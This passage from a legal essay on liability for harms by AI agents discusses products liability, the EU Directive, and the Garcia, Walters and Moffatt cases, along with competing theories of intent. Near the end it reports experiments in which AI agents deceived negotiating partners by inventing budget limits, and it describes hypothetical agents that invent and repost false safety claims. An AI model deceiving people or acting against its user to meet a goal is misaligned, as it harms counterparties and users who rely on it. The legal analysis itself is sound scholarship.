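His argument starts with the common assumption that section 402A was written for manufacturing defects. On that assumption, the 1998 Restatement defined such defects as departures from the product's design, and so from what the manufacturer evidently intended. It treated malfunctions the same way. This works for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. An airbag that meets that specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt.

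Developers often define the goal of an AI safety measure as a safe outcome, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content." Any harm the measure was supposed to prevent then departs from the developer's intention and counts as a malfunction, even if the developer took great care and nobody could have prevented the failure. The result is strict liability, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax."

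The confirmation step shows how the tax could work. If the step's stated goal is to keep all false safety details from being published, the 100 harms that still occur count as malfunctions. The developer would then pay $500,000 in damages and $600,000 for the step, or $1,100,000 in total. A developer that left the step out would owe $1,000,000, assuming that courts could identify the 200 harms the step would have prevented. Leaving it out would therefore save the developer $100,000, although including it would make society $400,000 better off.

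Geistfeld would fix this by returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. Building on work by Michael Green, he reads it as a kind of warranty that tort law imposes on sellers. Under this reading, a product malfunctions when it frustrates consumers' expectations of safety. A court would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers expected after an adequate warning of its limits. Informed consumers do not expect a confirmation step to catch every error, so the remaining 100 harms would not automatically make the developer liable. The developer would then include the step, because paying $600,000 would avoid $1,000,000 in damages.

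The remedy relies heavily on warnings. Developers can shape what consumers expect, as Herbosch points out, so a developer that warned of almost everything might owe very little. Warnings also never reach bystanders, who have no expectations of a product they did not know was in use. A court might avoid the tax more simply by inferring the developer's intention from the measure's tested performance. If the developer designed the measure to stop two-thirds of harmful listings and it did so, it worked as intended.

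Other scholars would make AI companies pay for all the harm their systems cause, because opaque systems make negligence and defects hard to prove. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld argues that the theory behind this proposal is biased towards strict liability. In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Zachary Henderson (2026) also rejects blanket strict liability for AI harms, noting that an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. He thinks negligence and products liability are flexible enough for most cases and would leave potentially catastrophic activities to specific legislation.

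### What the courts have decided

The leading US ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbot characters, after her son Sewell died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of her claims, including those for products liability. Garcia had complained about what the characters told her son and about the app's design, which did not confirm users' ages and gave the characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

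Conway was deciding only whether the case could go forward if Garcia's allegations were true, and she did not find that the app was defective. In July 2025 she refused permission for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. Character.AI later settled, as Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Settlements compensate families, but they can end a case before the evidence Sharkey hopes for becomes public.

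Conway's distinction would matter a great deal in the retail case. The claimant's lawyers could complain that the AI agent published false words, which sounds like a complaint about expression, or that it could publish safety claims without any check, which sounds like one about design. Both complaints describe the same event, so much may depend on how the lawyers word theirs.

Later court decisions have done little to settle whether AI is a product. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered at least nine California lawsuits against OpenAI to proceed together. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026), but its name does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April, a federal judge refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the state cases would not resolve all of the suit's claims, according to the Daily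 Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 university shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports.

Claimants can also succeed without products liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, while courts were still deciding whether such features are products.

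This litigation extended to AI agents in October 2026, when eight states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states also raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's intention, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

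### The new EU rules

European lawmakers have answered some of these questions by statute. Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Software, including AI, counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The Directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so a dispute over content and design like the one in *Garcia* could still arise.

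A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release, and the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This would make it hard for a developer to use an AI agent's unpredictability as a defence.

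The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions.

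The Directive allows compensation only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot recover purely financial loss.

Member states must have national laws in place by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, a claimant cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. National laws may differ on whether a company can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time.

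### Where AI agents strain the framing

In the United States, a developer that runs an AI agent on its own servers and charges for the results looks more like a service provider than a seller of goods. Herbosch considers this the strongest case for calling AI a service, but still expects courts to treat AI agents as products. The retail AI agent fits Sharkey's idea of a product fairly well, because every customer gets the same system and only the instructions differ.

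Those instructions raise a second difficulty. A claimant must show that the product was defective when it reached the buyer, and the developer could argue that the trouble began with the user's demand for tenfold growth. The claimant could reply that developers sell AI agents to carry out open-ended instructions, so an ambitious sales target is ordinary use that a reasonable design should allow for. This reply is weaker if the user told the AI agent to say whatever it took to beat the rival.

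Product liability also fits deployers poorly. A business that uses an AI agent in its own shop has neither made nor sold it, but may have chosen its tools and turned off its safeguards. Under the EU Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it can be liable as a manufacturer, but this does not obviously cover a business that changes a few settings for its own use. Herbosch would apply negligence here, asking whether the deployer was careless in adopting the AI agent or in continuing to trust it.

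The most serious limit of products liability is that it excludes purely financial loss. Suppose the AI agent in the retail case also sells a charger and lists it with an invented power rating. A buyer trusts the rating, the charger overheats, and the fire does $400,000 of damage to the buyer's house. The buyer could sue the user for selling a mislabelled product, and could argue that the AI agent was itself defective because it could publish safety information without a check. The rival also lost $400,000 because of an invented claim in a listing, but its loss was in sales and reputation. Herbosch notes that products liability consistently bars recovery for purely economic loss, and that negligence law sometimes does.

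This limit also weakens the incentive to design safer AI agents. The confirmation step would cost $600,000 and prevent 200 harms, for a total saving of $1,000,000. If half of those harms were lost sales, the developer would avoid only $500,000 in products liability, so it would have a financial reason to leave the step out even though the total saving would justify it.

Defenders of the framing accept that products liability need not cover every loss. Herbosch argues that tort law needs targeted refinements and that negligence remains available alongside products liability. The rival might also sue the user for false advertising, which does not require a defective product. Henderson expects insurance to cover most harms that fall outside tort law. Insurance could compensate the rival, but if the rival had to buy the policy, it would be paying to protect itself against a risk that the developer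 could have reduced for $0.60 a run.

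## Ayres and Balkin's objective standards for agents without intentions

Since products liability would not cover the rival's lost sales, the rival would look for a claim based on the false statements. One candidate in US law is injurious falsehood, which compensates a business for financial loss from a false statement about its goods. The business usually has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. An employee who invented the safety claims would have known they were false, but the user of an AI agent that invented them may never have read them.

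The law on speech, copyright and crime often makes liability depend on mens rea, but Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. A business might therefore escape liability by using a program in place of a person. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards, which judge conduct against a benchmark such as reasonable care, whatever the actor was thinking.

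### Presumed intent and reasonable care

One of Ayres and Balkin's two solutions is for courts to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its acts. The other is to set intent aside and ask whether the people who design, maintain and use the program took reasonable care. Both have precedents. In contract law, courts judge a party's intention by what a reasonable person would have understood, and in negligence law, they hold people to a common standard of care regardless of intent.

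The presumption of intent goes further than the law on intentional wrongs, to which Ayres and Balkin compare it. They cite section 8A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, but the comment they quote covers an actor who knows that the consequences are certain or substantially certain, and many foreseeable consequences are far from certain. In a shorter version of the essay for Oxford's law faculty blog, they tie the presumption to what the actor knew, which brings back the question of what a program knows. The presumption also covers only consequences, so a court could presume that the retail AI agent intended to take customers from the rival, as any competitor may, without deciding whether the agent knew the claims were false.

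Reasonable care would therefore be the usual standard. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people behind an AI agent would be liable for carelessness. Rules that already demand reasonable care or more would stay as they are. For example, a company that used an AI agent to manage clients' money as a fiduciary would still owe them the highest standard of care. Otherwise, it could lower its duty by replacing its human advisers with AI.

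### Three routes to the people behind the program

Ayres and Balkin treat humans and their companies as the only responsible parties, and they describe three ways to hold them responsible. People would be responsible for what an AI agent does on their behalf, as principals are for their agents' contracts and employers are for their employees' wrongs. They could also be liable for careless design, training or supervision. A company that hosts a program for others to use would have to make it reasonably safe in ordinary circumstances if a reasonable person would know that it might cause harm.

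These routes combine the two earlier framings. Responsibility for acts on one's behalf and for careless supervision comes from agency law, while the design standard comes from products liability and its risk-utility test. Ayres and Balkin therefore do not have to show that software can be a legal agent or that it is always a product.

The combination leaves open whose conduct a court should measure. Suppose the user carefully checks every listing that names a competitor, but the AI agent puts the false claims in an email to customers that the user had no reason to expect. If the court measures the user's conduct, the user took reasonable care and would not be liable. But if a human employee had sent the email, an equally careful employer could have been vicariously liable. Ayres and Balkin do not say which of their principles prevails in such a case. They equate holding AI agents to objective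 standards with holding people to reasonable care, which favors the user, but they also insist that replacing a human agent should not reduce anyone's duty, which favors the competitor.

### The argument from liberty

A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a newspaper reporter carelessly but honestly accuses a senator of taking bribes, the senator therefore loses. Ayres and Balkin would let the senator win if an AI system that the newspaper carelessly designed published the same accusation, so they need a reason to treat the newspaper more harshly for using a program.

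Their reason is that mental-state requirements exist to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for threats must prove that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, though recklessness is enough. Justice Elena Kagan explained that people who are unsure where the legal line falls, or fear the expense of a legal fight, may censor their own lawful speech. Requiring a guilty state of mind reduces this chilling effect, but it also protects some speech that the state could otherwise punish. A program has no liberty to lose and does not censor itself for fear of prosecution, so Ayres and Balkin see no liberty interest to weigh against the harm it does.

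But the threat of liability can chill a developer, even if the program itself cannot be chilled. A company that faced a negligence suit over any false statement about a politician might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians, and users would lose accurate answers along with false ones. The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, and its protection of advertising rests on listeners' interest in receiving information. Ayres and Balkin reply that the level of protection is generally the same whether it is based on the interests of speakers or listeners. A speaker who defames a public figure with actual malice is liable even if listeners wanted to hear the story.

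This reply shows that listeners' rights do not add to the protection a human speaker already has, but not why listeners should get less protection when a program produces the words. If the level of protection is the same whether it rests on speakers' or listeners' rights, actual malice should be the test for chatbots too. Ayres and Balkin's better argument is that programs have no subjective intentions, so a claimant could never prove that a program acted with actual malice. A court could still look for actual malice among the developer's employees, but it would rarely find any, because they do not read a chatbot's answers before users do.

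### Defamation and copyright

In Ayres and Balkin's main example, a person asks a language model to list someone's crimes and gets invented offences with dates. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because journalists are expected to investigate before they publish and a language model only predicts text. The model's designers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks and keep updating the system. They should also warn users when a model is especially likely to defame someone, but a warning would not excuse careless design. If one company trains the model, another fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, each company's duty depends on its role.

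Ayres and Balkin argue that people who publish a model's output do have intentions, so ordinary defamation law applies to them, with two adjustments. Someone who writes a prompt to obtain damaging material about a public figure, whether or not the material is true, acts with actual malice. Users must also take reasonable steps to verify what they publish, since a reasonable person knows that models produce false statements. Ayres and Balkin accept that models may one day become reliable enough for users to trust without checking.

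A copyright owner need not prove intent to show infringement, but "willful" infringement can bring statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. Courts now compare an individual output with an individual original, which is impractical for a system that can generate endless new works. Ayres and Balkin instead propose a safe harbour based on fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. An AI company would qualify by taking reasonable steps to reduce infringement, such as filtering prompts and outputs and removing material when owners ask. The filters would not have to catch every copy. Because fair use is a defence, the company would normally have to prove that it had taken these steps, whereas a defamed person would have to prove that the company had been careless.

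### *Walters*, *Moffatt* and AB 316

In May 2025, six months after the essay, a Georgia court issued the first US ruling on alleged defamation by a chatbot. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, finding neither negligence nor actual malice. Riehl had not believed the output, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

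The court's negligence analysis came fairly close to what Ayres and Balkin propose. It considered OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, which the company's expert called "industry-leading" without contradiction. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would make mistakes, but the court replied that this would amount to strict liability. Walters would probably have lost under Ayres and Balkin's test too, since he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's disclaimers, which had warned Riehl, the reader, but could not protect a person in Walters's position if a reader believed the output anyway.

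The court in *Walters* kept the mental-state test for actual malice and applied it to OpenAI's staff. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes Judge Tracie Cason's finding that there was no evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" the output was probably false. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) notes that the company's general awareness that ChatGPT sometimes makes things up was not enough. Under this approach, a public figure could hardly ever prove actual malice against a chatbot's developer, unless perhaps someone had already alerted the company to the particular falsehood. Ayres and Balkin feared this immunity, though *Walters* is weak evidence of how a stronger case would end.

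In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt won a small claim against the airline in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to its webpage, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called the argument "a remarkable submission." He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

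*Moffatt* is a simple example of the objective approach because Rivers never asked what the chatbot knew or intended. The airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. He inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot and the webpage, and from the airline's failure to explain why customers should check one against the other. In *Walters*, the lack of evidence about proper procedures counted against the claimant. A reasonable care standard can therefore produce very different results depending on how much the claimant has to prove about a system the defendant controls. Moffatt, unlike Walters, was also a paying customer who had relied on what the chatbot said.

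California has since barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, though two business groups had worried that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about AI systems.

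The law has a limited effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant who had used this defence successfully, and explains that claimants must still prove every element of their case. If the rival sued the user in California for injurious falsehood, the user could not blame the AI agent's autonomy but could still say, "I did not know the claims were false," unless the mental-state rule also changed.

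### Reasonable care in the retail case

Suppose the AI agent writes 200 listings that mention competitors, and checking them costs the user $50 each, or $10,000. If the checks cut the risk of a $400,000 loss to the rival from 5% to 1%, the expected loss falls from $20,000 to $4,000. That $16,000 reduction exceeds the cost of the checks, so a reasonable user would make them. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, failing to read the listings could itself make the user liable, whereas a user may be safer leaving them unread if liability depends on knowledge.

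The developer and the deployer would have to show reasonable care in testing for invented claims and adding safeguards. Ayres and Balkin apply the test for defective design within defamation law, which compensates damage to reputation. A court that did the same for injurious falsehood could award the rival its lost sales, avoiding the limit on financial loss in products liability. The court would still have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable, and Kolt doubts that this requirement suits such unpredictable systems. Federal false-advertising law generally does not require proof of intent, so the rival may not need any reform to sue the user, and the gap is narrower than the essay's opening suggests.

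### Whether AI conduct can count as intentional

Daniel Gervais and John Nay present the main challenge to this framing in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They criticise what they call "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack mental states, and cite Ayres and Balkin as an example. They argue that courts infer intent from conduct, and convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to them. Legal intent, on this account, has never been simply a description of a mental state. In their view, the useful question is when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

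Gervais and Nay propose five factors: how much initiative the system takes, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and how risky the setting is. A system might meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law, where punishment requires someone who deserves blame. Humans would remain responsible in either case.

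They support the first two factors with experiments. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to set up a web server while the test environment obstructed it with missing software, denied permissions and corrupted files. It changed its methods but never changed its goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents consistently misrepresented their positions without being told to, for example by inventing budget limits. The second result is more relevant to the retail case, because it suggests that an AI agent told only to make money may lie to do so. Persistence is weaker evidence, since a chess program also adapts to every obstacle while pursuing one goal. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction, so an independent replication would be useful.

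The disagreement is smaller than the criticism implies, because Ayres and Balkin would also have courts ascribe intentions to programs where necessary, as Gervais and Nay acknowledge in a footnote. The consequences still differ, since Gervais and Nay point out that intentional wrongs carry broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages. If a platform deleted the false safety claims and the AI agent reposted them in new words, Gervais and Nay's factors would support treating the conduct as intentional. The user might then face punitive damages for reposts they neither wanted nor knew about, whereas a test of reasonable care would limit liability to the user's own carelessness. Two of the factors, the difficulty of explaining a system and the risk of the setting, are good reasons for making a defendant prove more, but they are not evidence of purpose, and a court can require more proof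 without finding intent.

Gervais and Nay also look for recklessness in the human decision to deploy an agent. As evidence accumulates that AI agents deceive people to achieve their goals, companies will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk. This approach could fill part of the gap without changing mens rea. But it may be limited, because in *Walters* general knowledge that a system makes mistakes did not amount to recklessness about a particular falsehood.

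Writing in 2024, Ayres and Balkin limited their claim about intentions to AI agents of the kind "we currently have". The simulations in which Claude Mythos 5 made attacks it could identify as harmful do not prove that a model has intentions, but they make it harder to assume that evidence of something like knowledge will never exist. The case for objective standards could survive such evidence, because even a system that knew its claims were false would not obviously have a liberty of speech that the law should protect at the rival's expense.

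In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents to support their rule that agents refuse illegal actions. Older proposals of this kind translated a few rules into computer code, but current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. A duty that depended on knowledge would again raise the question of what an AI agent knows. O'Keefe and colleagues intend their proposal to complement liability for developers, deployers and users, especially where liability is a weak safeguard. Their main example is government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Liability is also weak when a user cannot pay damages, a problem the AI agent would avoid by refusing to publish the false claims.
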